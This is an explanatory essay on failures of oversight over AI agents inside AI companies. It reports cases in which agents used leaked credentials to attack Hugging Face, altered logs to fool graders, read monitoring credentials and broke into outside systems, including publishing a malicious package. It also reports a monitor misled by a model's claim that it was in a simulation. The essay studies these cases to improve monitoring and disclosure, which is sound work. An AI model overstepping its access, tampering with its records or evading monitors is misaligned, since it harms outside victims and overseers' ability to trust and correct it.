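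The evidence had been in OpenAI's logs all along. One agent wrote that using a leaked credential against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, analysed the records and counted about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the board. They found that about 700 agents took part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Anyone who had read a few dozen of those messages on 11 July would probably have understood that something was badly wrong.

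The logs are useful only if agents cannot change them. METR and Redwood found that agents had put a lot of effort into altering the records of their own actions to fool the program that scored the test. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors rely on. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

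### Anthropic's old transcripts

OpenAI's public admission on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that began on 23 July. Staff stopped all such tests that day, and by the next day they had identified three intrusions that had gone unnoticed for up to three or four months.

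In each test, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding with Irregular, which built the tests, left the connection open, and Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. Individual runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so anyone watching one live would have had ample time to stop it.

None of the three affected organisations had raised the alarm before Anthropic began contacting them on 27 July, and the two it could reach at first had not noticed anything. In one case Claude had published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of code, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for such threats. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package after about an hour. Anthropic did not connect the incident with its tests until it read the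 transcripts.

The victim of an agent's intrusion has less evidence than the agent's developer. An agent that guesses a weak password leaves much the same traces as a human intruder, and even a firm that notices them cannot easily tell who sent the agent. Hugging Face was unusual because it could detect intrusions well and analyse thousands of events quickly.

Anthropic's first search also missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR to examine. The set contained a fourth intrusion, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, or 1.9 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known intrusions and nothing else as serious. Infosecurity Magazine dates the disclosure of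 the fourth case to 9 September.

Finding the known cases again is some evidence that the method works. But a search for signs of internet access cannot find a failure that stayed inside the company's systems, such as an agent that quietly weakened a safety test. The second pass also relied on Claude to recognise misconduct by Claude, and a model may not recognise its own mistakes.

The UK government's AI Security Institute reported a further case on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during one of the institute's own tests on the live internet, to which the testers had deliberately given it access. The institute had neither built the model nor suffered the harm.

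### How much of the record people read

AI companies produce far more transcripts than their staff could read. Pistillo and colleagues combined several of Anthropic's published figures to estimate the share that people check for safety. Automatic monitors on the company's most-used internal platform flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, which is one or two in every thousand. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week, and people read about 50:

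50 ÷ 50,000,000 = 0.0001 per cent

50 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.00005 per cent

So people read at most about one transcript in a million. Pistillo and colleagues infer that OpenAI's systems escalated between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 internal coding sessions for review. That share is at least ten times as high, but it counts sessions the systems escalated rather than transcripts people read, so it doesn't show that OpenAI is more careful.

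These shares count only dedicated safety review. An engineer who starts an agent usually looks at some of what it did, but mostly to see whether the work is finished. Someone who runs dozens of agents cannot follow them all.

Anthropic wrote that real-time monitoring of logs from the tests in which the intrusions happened would have helped to reveal the problem sooner, and that both it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts more thoroughly. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of agents' written reasoning on coding by its own staff and paid less attention to research work such as training and tests. Both companies had deliberately switched safeguards off in their tests, and they monitored those tests least closely.

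Reading a random sample would not have helped much. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review contained an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 50 randomly chosen runs a week would have needed nine years on average to find one. Reviewers instead read the runs that monitors flag, so an intrusion the monitors miss will probably go unread.

Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught its three main cases. The monitors that can block an action as it happens caught them reliably. One that reads transcripts afterwards missed the most serious case, the malicious package, because Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this. The agent's written reasoning could also mislead a human reader who had only a few minutes for each transcript.

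Flagging a failure is also of little use if nobody acts on it quickly. Pistillo and colleagues describe an OpenAI incident in which the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the run took another 2.5 hours. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents were using one agent's discovery within hours.

Many flags at once would make the delay longer. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 a week, reading them all would take 100 weeks. Pistillo and colleagues accept that staff would probably work faster in an emergency, but nobody has shown how much faster.

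### Missed, overruled or disclosed late

OpenAI's staff received three warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, the team that saw the message board did not get the news to the people who later needed it. Boeing's simulator result about the 737 MAX had also failed to reach the people who needed it. On 27 June, the responders knew that the agents had built a message board but decided that the test could go on. After 5 July, the security team acted, but on too narrow a view of the problem. Nothing here suggests that staff were hiding what they had seen.

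OpenAI had overruled its testers before. In April 2025, some expert testers felt that the behaviour of an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, was slightly off. OpenAI released the update on 25 April anyway, because the standard tests and a trial with a small share of users looked good. ChatGPT began to flatter people and endorse poor ideas, and users complained over the weekend. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April and admitted a few days later that releasing it had been the wrong call.

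The trial with users was a staged release, but it measured how users rated the model. People tend to like being agreed with, so flattery could raise those ratings, and OpenAI had no test before release that measured flattery itself. Unlike Google's employees with Buzz, some testers noticed that something was wrong, but they had only an impression, while all the numbers were favourable.

Nobody was looking when Anthropic's four intrusions happened, so there was no warning to overrule. Once staff found the first three, they told the organisations within three days and the public within six. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it found the connection and announced it the next day. Both companies disclosed much faster than the chemical and asbestos companies did, although Hugging Face had already made the attack on it public, and OpenAI could not have expected to keep its part quiet for long.

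Two other incidents took longer to come out. OpenAI's agents interfered in June 2026 with the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government learned of it only in September. Google confirmed in September, after a press report, that an incident had occurred in May during its tests of Gemini models. These dates alone do not show concealment, because they do not show when each company first knew. Anthropic also published its January intrusion in September, but had found it only in August. Whatever the reason for the delay, a government that hears after three months has lost the chance to check its systems while the traces are fresh. And because Google spoke only after the press did, it is unclear whether it would have disclosed the incident unprompted.

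### What the companies reply

OpenAI concedes "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing how it handled them. It stresses that the agents were running without the safeguards in its customers' versions. In its experiments after the incident, the instructions and software its products normally use reduced the agents' tendency to break into other systems by more than 99%.

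The company also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI designed its new checks after studying this attack and, for its investigation, had tuned its monitoring to the kinds of behaviour involved. Detecting this attack is therefore weak evidence that the monitoring would detect a different one. A more convincing change is that OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. On 27 June they let the test continue. The run that took 2.5 hours to stop suggests that the new rule may be hard to follow.

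Critics wanted OpenAI to release more detail, and sooner. In Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), published three days after the company's admission, OpenAI called the attack unprecedented and promised a technical report once its review was complete. Greg Brockman, its president, had avoided journalists' questions the day before, saying the investigation was still under way. The report appeared on 26 August. Forlini notes that it omits the instructions researchers had given the agents. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that the report doesn't explain what OpenAI's employees were thinking.

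That objection is serious, because the logs do not record the staff's decisions. OpenAI's account makes clear that the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, but not why. They may have thought the behaviour harmless, assumed that someone else was dealing with it, or not wanted to interrupt colleagues' work. The outside investigation could not explain their decision either, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, which left out the weeks when its staff had seen the warnings.

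Anthropic later changed its explanation. In July it called its three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the model, because Claude had been told it had no internet access and so mistook real systems for part of the exercise. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. Researchers had rerun the malicious package incident from points in its transcript, with clearer evidence that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them in most cases, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards whatever allowed it to continue, and its conduct as reckless.

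Anthropic still says the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that Irregular said its own investigation was continuing and that it appreciated Anthropic's openness. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR examine all four cases for at least eight weeks. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents occurred and to employees, who may share confidential information with it.

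## What would bring warnings out of AI companies?

Warnings inside an AI company can fail to reach outsiders in several ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Nobody may see the warning, as when old transcripts of Anthropic's four intrusions went unread for months. Staff may see it but fail to get it to anyone who will act, as happened at OpenAI in May and June 2026. Or the company may know and keep quiet, as DuPont did about PFOA. METR could examine Anthropic's intrusions only because Anthropic agreed.

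### Reports that the law requires

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's database entry *California SB 53* (2025). The law covers developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", models. The largest must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use. According to the law firm ZwillGen, smaller frontier developers don't have to send these summaries, but no frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

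Every frontier developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, or 24 hours if people are in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt. Members of the public can report one too, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains. A company that found an AI agent in its systems could therefore file a report itself, if it could tell what it had found.

The 15 days run from the day the company discovers the incident, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Anthropic's earliest known intrusion happened in January 2026, and its staff found it in August. Even if such an intrusion counts as critical under the law, the deadline would have fallen about seven months after the event. The rule can speed up disclosure of incidents staff know about, but it doesn't make them look for others.

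The public may never see these reports. The California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law, and officials must consider trade secrets and security before passing them to other parts of government. The duty to report also works only if companies obey it. In 1981, American chemical firms already had to tell EPA about substantial risks, but EPA received DuPont's results 20 years later, from a lawyer.

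SB 53 also provides what the California Legislature's analysis of the bill describes as "enhanced whistleblower protections" for employees who report AI safety violations. These protections help when a warning has stalled or a company is withholding it, because someone inside already knows about the hazard. The statute refers to "covered employees", so a contractor or a colleague in an unrelated department may not qualify.

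The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, but he has used older laws against OpenAI. On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta sued the company over the Hugging Face attack, claiming a public nuisance and unfair competition (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that the attack was one of 80 known incidents. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also says that the company's "lack of transparency" hides the full extent of its violations (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company had found. No court has tested these claims. If the case goes ahead, it could bring out internal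 documents, as lawsuits did with asbestos and PFOA, though probably long after the events.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Delaney and colleagues describe its text as substantially identical to California's, so it mostly adds a second state that can enforce the same duties. Neither law sets a minimum standard for a company's plan. Illinois's SB 315 goes further in one respect by requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance (Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*).

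### Does the EU's AI Act cover internal use?

Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, treats it as an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers systems that companies use internally. The argument for coverage is that the Act applies to companies that put a system "into service", which can include using it themselves, and to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output. The argument against coverage rests on two exceptions, one for systems that a company develops and uses for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development", and another for research, testing and development before a system goes on sale or into service.

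The exception's scope depends largely on the word "sole". OpenAI could hardly claim it for its coding agent, which it sells and which its lawyers and recruiters also use. An unreleased model that researchers use only to build the next model is a harder case, and the most important one for early warnings.

The dispute matters less for companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, because the code also covers a company's own use of its models. Signatories must tell the European AI Office how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

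### What researchers want companies to disclose

The American laws let companies decide most of what a report contains. Delaney and colleagues propose a common standard, under which a company would write a new report whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would examine the means, motive and opportunity for misconduct by the model and by staff who could misuse it.

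Evidence of a model's means includes tests of its abilities. Evidence of motive includes "honeypot" tests, which tempt a model to misbehave when it appears to be unobserved, and records of actual misbehaviour. Opportunity depends on the model's permissions and on how closely the company monitors it. For staff, the report would cover security vetting and access controls in a confidential annex for regulators only, because these details could help a malicious employee.

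Delaney and colleagues leave out honest mistakes, such as faulty code from a model given a task that was too hard for it. A regulator who read only these reports would miss most of the failures that OpenAI's researchers see in their daily work.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes questions that a company could answer without giving away much. What share of changes to its training systems does a human expert review? Do its models usually run without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days? Has the company tried to make a model fool the company's monitors? The public would get summaries, while regulators and trusted outsiders would get details such as how the company divides its computing power. The paper concedes that confidentiality cannot protect a company from a regulator that dislikes what it finds.

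Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to meet a minimum standard for disclosing how much of their own work they have handed to agents. They think the share of code that AI writes is no longer informative, because at Anthropic it is already above 90 per cent. They would instead measure how much checking and decision-making people still do, and they want CAISI, a US government centre for AI standards, to develop the measures.

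A company could test its checks by planting flaws in its agents' work and counting how many nobody caught. Suppose it plants 100 flaws. Its automatic monitors flag 90, and the people who review those flags recognise 60 as real problems. The monitors missed 10 per cent, but the whole system missed 40 per cent. American airport security already tests its screeners this way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays. A company's results may overstate how well its checks work, because people and AI models both behave differently when they suspect a test. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers at any AI company.

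They would also add up the time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. In the OpenAI incident that took 2.5 hours to stop, these stages took 15, 3 and 150 minutes, or 168 minutes in total. Almost 90 per cent of the delay came after a person began reviewing the flag, so a faster monitor would have made little difference.

To measure how much agents decide, companies would list the decisions they reserve for people, such as starting a large training run, and report any that an agent made anyway. They would also disclose how much computing power agents can use without permission and how often staff reject deliberately bad proposals from agents.

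A company that scored itself could make these figures look better than they are, so Pistillo and colleagues want outsiders to check the figures. They doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough. During METR's largest assessment of Anthropic, a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway.

### Assessors inside the company

An *embedded assessor* is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company, usually in its offices, with employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. Nuclear plants, banks and meat producers already have inspectors on site, but outside testers of AI have mostly received a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

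In the first pilot, in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. He found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. One could cause the system to misclassify agents' activity, making the monitors much less likely to check it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without inside knowledge. Anthropic learned without an accident that its monitoring could have missed warnings.

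For the second pilot, an investigation after the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site at OpenAI. They could not question the model involved, and there were so many records that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators even if its rivals did not follow. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised outsiders "employee-like access" too.

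Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can demand narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR can dispute a redaction publicly without revealing what it covers. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. Other evaluators have less favourable terms; SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

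OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study the models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

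These assessors have less freedom than employees. Apollo can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved, and it can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But it can say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

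The limits on assessors' contact with staff matter most when a warning has stalled. Internal messages from 27 June, or a conversation with an employee who was not on an approved list, might explain why OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue. The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilots do not meet Altman's pledge. On the published terms that is right, because assessors, unlike employees, need permission to talk to staff. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to what Altman pledged.

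### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they agreed to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what they can tell the public.

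OpenAI says its four pilots support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the pilots are enough to satisfy the accord, the accord requires less than Altman had promised. A company that breaks a public promise may still face legal trouble, since part of Bonta's case is that OpenAI's safety assurances were deceptive.

The table compares how much each route would help when nobody saw the warning, when it stalled inside the company, and when the company withheld it.

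| Route | Nobody saw it | It stalled inside | The company withheld it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | No, the deadline starts at discovery | Partly, if staff recognise an incident | Only if the company obeys or an outsider reports |
| Whistleblower protection | No | Yes, if someone will speak | Yes, if someone will speak |
| Internal risk reports | Partly, if writing them makes staff look | Partly | Hardly, since the company writes them |
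| Planted flaws and response times | Yes, they measure what goes unseen | Yes, they measure delay | Only if outsiders check the figures |
| Embedded assessors | Yes, within their scope | Yes, if staff can talk to them | Yes, if they can publish |
| White House accord | Depends on the auditors' access | Depends on the auditors' access | Depends on their right to publish |

### Objections

Companies worry most about trade secrets. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. An assessor may overhear a conversation or see an unrelated system, then take a job with a competitor. Charnock and colleagues answer that companies can supply the computers, log what assessors do and impose a waiting period before they join a rival. Many AI company employees can join a rival without such a wait.

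Redactions are harder to resolve, because the facts a company most wants to protect may be the ones that show how dangerous a model is. METR (2026) saw the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model and assessed whether the redactions were justified. Readers could then learn whether a redaction mattered without learning the secret. But a company can also leave evidence out of a report entirely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that another Anthropic report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, and METR did not judge whether leaving it out was appropriate.

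Having assessors work on site can reduce some security risks. Someone who tests a model remotely needs credentials that a hacker could steal, while an assessor in the building can use the company's own protected machines. But each assessor is one more person who could leak something, so companies need to vet them.

Assessors also create legal risk, because their findings can become evidence. A US court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A company that invites assessors may therefore produce evidence against itself, a risk its rivals can avoid by refusing them. This is a good reason to make assessments compulsory for all AI companies.

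AI companies must spend staff time on contracts, equipment and supervision, and the few organisations qualified to do this work may have to take people off other safety tests. Much of the preparation is the same as for a new employee, and shared contracts would reduce it. Accidents also cost money. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", though nobody can show that an assessor would have prevented it.

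The most serious objection is that assessors may come to depend on the companies they examine, which choose them and sometimes pay them. Anthropic will fund the work of Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

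The nine asbestos companies that paid for the Saranac experiments owned the results. METR has a much stronger position at Anthropic because it can publish without approval. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Even so, an assessor who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, though a bank doesn't choose its inspectors. Illinois's law makes audits compulsory but leaves each company to hire its own auditor.

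## Which precedents do AI agents resemble?

Anthropic compares the people who watch AI agents to bank inspectors. Writers have mostly drawn precedents for the agents themselves from laboratories, cars and aircraft. No single precedent fits, because different agent failures resemble those of different technologies.

### The five questions

AI companies' staff usually work with a new model before anyone else, and more heavily than any one customer does. In that respect they resemble the early X-ray workers. But Dally's X-ray tube burned Dally himself, whereas an agent that leaves its test environment harms the owner of the computer it reaches next. The vaccine plant in Lanzhou is a closer precedent, because the first known cases there were among people at the institute next door.

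X-rays caused burns within weeks and leukaemia after decades, and the harms from AI agents may have a similar range of delays. Someone whose database is deleted by an agent finds out almost at once, while a programmer who is gradually losing the ability to check an agent's work may not notice the change from day to day.

The company that holds an AI agent's transcripts can trace harm to its cause if someone reads them. Gulfstream was in the same position with its data from the G650's early rolls. The organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had only their own evidence, as did the laboratories in the American *Salmonella* outbreak.

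Staff warnings stalled at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face, as the simulator result did at Boeing. Outsiders reporting harm from AI agents have gotten better responses than the hospitals that complained about the Therac-25. But Hugging Face had its own evidence and published it, and Jason Lemkin, whose database Replit's agent deleted, had a large audience. A customer without evidence or an audience might get a less helpful response.

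So far OpenAI and Anthropic have behaved more like Goodrich, which promptly reported its workers' liver cancers, than like DuPont. But the deaths at Goodrich and the attack on Hugging Face would both have been hard to hide. A failure that never touched an outside system would be a harder test of a company's openness, because the company could keep it quiet, as the vinyl chloride manufacturers did with their animal tests.

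### A car maker's campus or a pathogen laboratory

More than a year before the attack on Hugging Face, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, compared AI companies to laboratories testing new pathogens, which can leak if staff do not control conditions such as air pressure (*AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, 2025). He contrasted them with car makers, which can drive a faulty prototype around their own campus without hurting pedestrians outside. He wanted AI companies at least to log all internal use of their models, search the logs and follow up anything worrying. Anthropic later found its intrusions by searching old logs.

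One reader of Adler's post preferred test planes as the analogy. Engineers can test the parts on the ground, but eventually someone has to fly the whole aircraft, which can then damage its surroundings. Adler replied that he wanted an analogy that conveyed that a breach of containment might be irreparable. After reviewing several industries, including experimental aircraft and nuclear reactor research, Stix and colleagues chose similar precedents. They judged biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides most like AI in how fast, how widely and how irreversibly harm can spread.

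Both halves of Adler's comparison can apply to the same company, depending on what its agents can reach. An agent that fails to finish a job, or deletes a file on an isolated machine, does its damage on the company's own campus. The agents that crashed OpenAI's package store also did their damage there, a week before other agents reached another company, Hugging Face.

A network connection is the most direct way out, but there are two others. Agents write code that the company may sell, and they help build its next model, so an uncaught error can leave with the product. Similarly, a defect that the car maker's test drivers miss goes into every car it sells. Damage on the campus can also make a later escape harder to notice, as when OpenAI's agents weakened its internal monitoring.

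The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access, and the results suggest that access may matter a lot. IBTimes UK's *AI 'Lab Leaks' Could Be Harder to Contain Than COVID* reports that agents exceeded their instructions and acted on the open internet in 10 of 122 hacking-test runs, about one in 12. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to press a volunteer software maintainer into accepting malicious code, but a human reviewer refused it. Anthropic's first review found intrusions in only one in 23,500 runs, in tests it had meant to isolate. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the tests were different and exceeding instructions is a much looser category than breaking into a system.

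IBTimes UK also reports that security researchers have begun to call such failures "AI lab leaks". It argues that a pathogen needs a host, a border and time, while an agent needs only an open connection. An agent can get out faster, but it may be easier to stop afterwards. A virus multiplies in people the laboratory cannot control, whereas a company can shut down a model that runs on its own computers. But shutting it down does not undo what it has already done, such as publishing malicious code.

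The virologist Angela Rasmussen objects to what the comparison implies about her field. In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (2026), she writes that institutions, local and federal authorities and sometimes international bodies regulate virology, and that virologists are not allowed to take catastrophic risks. Laboratories do face more outside rules than AI companies, but those rules did not prevent the SARS escapes. A laboratory is therefore a better guide to how agents might escape than to how well anyone would supervise them.

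### What weakens every comparison

Copies of one model share its faults. If an unusual instruction has a 1 per cent chance of misleading any one worker and 1,000 people receive it, about ten will get it wrong, and some of the other 990 may notice the problem. If 1,000 copies of a model receive it instead, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the model has a fault the instruction triggers, the average is still ten failures. But there is a 99 per cent chance that no copy fails and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 fail together.

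Copies differ somewhat because chance and context affect what they do. About 500 of the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident, for example, did not join the attack. Even so, a clean record from 30,000 copies is weaker evidence than one from 30,000 independent workers, and the rule of three assumes independence. However, a company can repair a shared fault in every copy at once.

Agents also work faster than people can watch, so staff cannot check each step before the next one begins, as a flight-test team can. By August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour that employees worked, according to Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. The study also estimates how long an employee would need to read everything their agents write in a week. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, cites its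 estimates of 12 hours for marketing and communications staff, 43 for finance and accounting, and 424 for engineering and research, which is about two and a half times the number of hours in a week.

The estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which makes 424 hours about 6.4 million words. Staff don't have to read all of it, because they can run tests or have one agent review another. But they do have to know where to look, and agents are bad at telling them. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compares agents to children, one asking for help with a juice box as urgently as another asks for help with a bleeding finger.

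A third difference is who suffers from a mistake. Edison abandoned his lamp after he saw how it harmed Dally, and the du Pont family could lose their own home in an explosion. An escaped agent mostly harms strangers, and its maker usually faces consequences only if someone traces the failure back to it, as when the attack on Hugging Face delayed OpenAI's research.

Finally, unlike X-rays, which burn a hand whether or not anyone is measuring them, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. If it behaves well only for that reason, the test gives its developers false reassurance. Stix and colleagues are most worried that a company might unknowingly use "scheming" systems, which would covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, in its own research. They described this in 2025 as a possibility, not something that had happened.

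In Anthropic's worst known intrusion, Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. Ordinary internal use is better evidence than a staged test because the work is real, but only if someone examines what the agents did.

### Where each kind of failure should appear

The precedents and these differences suggest four expectations.

| Failure | Where it should begin | Who should notice | Nearest precedent |
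|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the company's own work | Inside | Staff, soon | Windows NT |
| Intrusions into outside systems | Inside | Perhaps the victim | Lanzhou vaccine plant |
| Harm to people unlike the staff | Outside | The people harmed | Thalidomide |
| Lost skill | Inside | Staff, late | Leukaemia in radiologists |

Errors that stop the work fit the expectation that producers meet a technology's hazards first. OpenAI, for example, can count the tasks its agents fail to finish. Errors that don't stop the work are harder to find. Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic has found no sign that the code is getting worse, but that is the company's own assessment. In 404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains*, a designer at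 another technology company said there was no way to judge whether so much agent-written code was sound or secure. Customers may therefore be the first to encounter some of these errors.

The expectation about intrusions is half right. The known cases mostly began inside AI companies, though the British institute's tests show that outside testers can cause them too. Hugging Face noticed one intrusion before OpenAI did, but Anthropic had to find all four of its own. On this evidence, an intrusion will most likely go unrecognised until the developer searches its records. But five cases are too few to be confident, and the count misses any intrusion that the victim blamed on a human hacker.

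The cases of Lemkin and Scott Shambaugh, whom an agent attacked in a post, support the expectation that harm to people unlike a company's staff will first appear outside the company. Both men worked in software and could make themselves heard, but nobody has counted similar harms to people further from the industry. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users is a partial exception, because some of OpenAI's testers sensed the problem before users complained.

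There is better evidence that the staff differ from the public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's employees with American adults. Among those who use AI at work, 59 per cent of the employees and 26 per cent of the public said it cut the time for a suitable task by at least three-quarters. Over half of the employees expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 per cent of American workers. These answers do not measure harm, but people who rely on AI this much may not run into the problems a beginner would.

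### Lost skill among AI company staff

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Some worried that their skills were fading as they delegated more. One said that debugging by hand had meant reading a lot of code and documentation that turned out not to matter, but that this reading taught them how the whole system worked. They learned much less of this when Claude went straight to the problem.

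The company calls the danger the "paradox of supervision" because supervising Claude takes coding skills that relying on it may erode. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem. Another employee worried less about losing skills than about losing the ability to use AI safely. If many people lost that ability, the other kinds of failure would also become harder to notice.

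Others were not worried. One engineer said they were "for sure atrophying" but thought the skills would come back if needed. Another said that testing ideas more quickly had sped up learning, and a third doubted that coding would ever return to the way it was. Some kept in practice by occasionally solving a problem without Claude.

The published findings quote these views but don't give the number of people who held each one. The answers were not anonymous, respondents worked for the company that sells Claude, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. Workers may also be unable to detect their own decline, according to a 2024 paper by Joyner and colleagues that draws on studies of automation in aviation and is cited in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026).

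Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 52 software developers. Those who had AI help scored lower on a test of understanding, except when they had used it to get explanations. The trial measured how people acquire a skill, so it does not show that experienced engineers lose one. Evidence of such loss is scarce. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, mentions at least three empirical studies of it. Two were by companies that sell AI, and their conclusions are more believable because they go against the companies' commercial interest.

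It is also unclear whether the loss begins at AI companies. Their staff use agents most heavily, but 404 Media found developers at ordinary technology firms who said they were also losing their ability to do their jobs. Nobody has compared the two groups. Scientific American (2026) quotes a researcher who expects the same difficulty in accounting and law if beginners lack hands-on experience.

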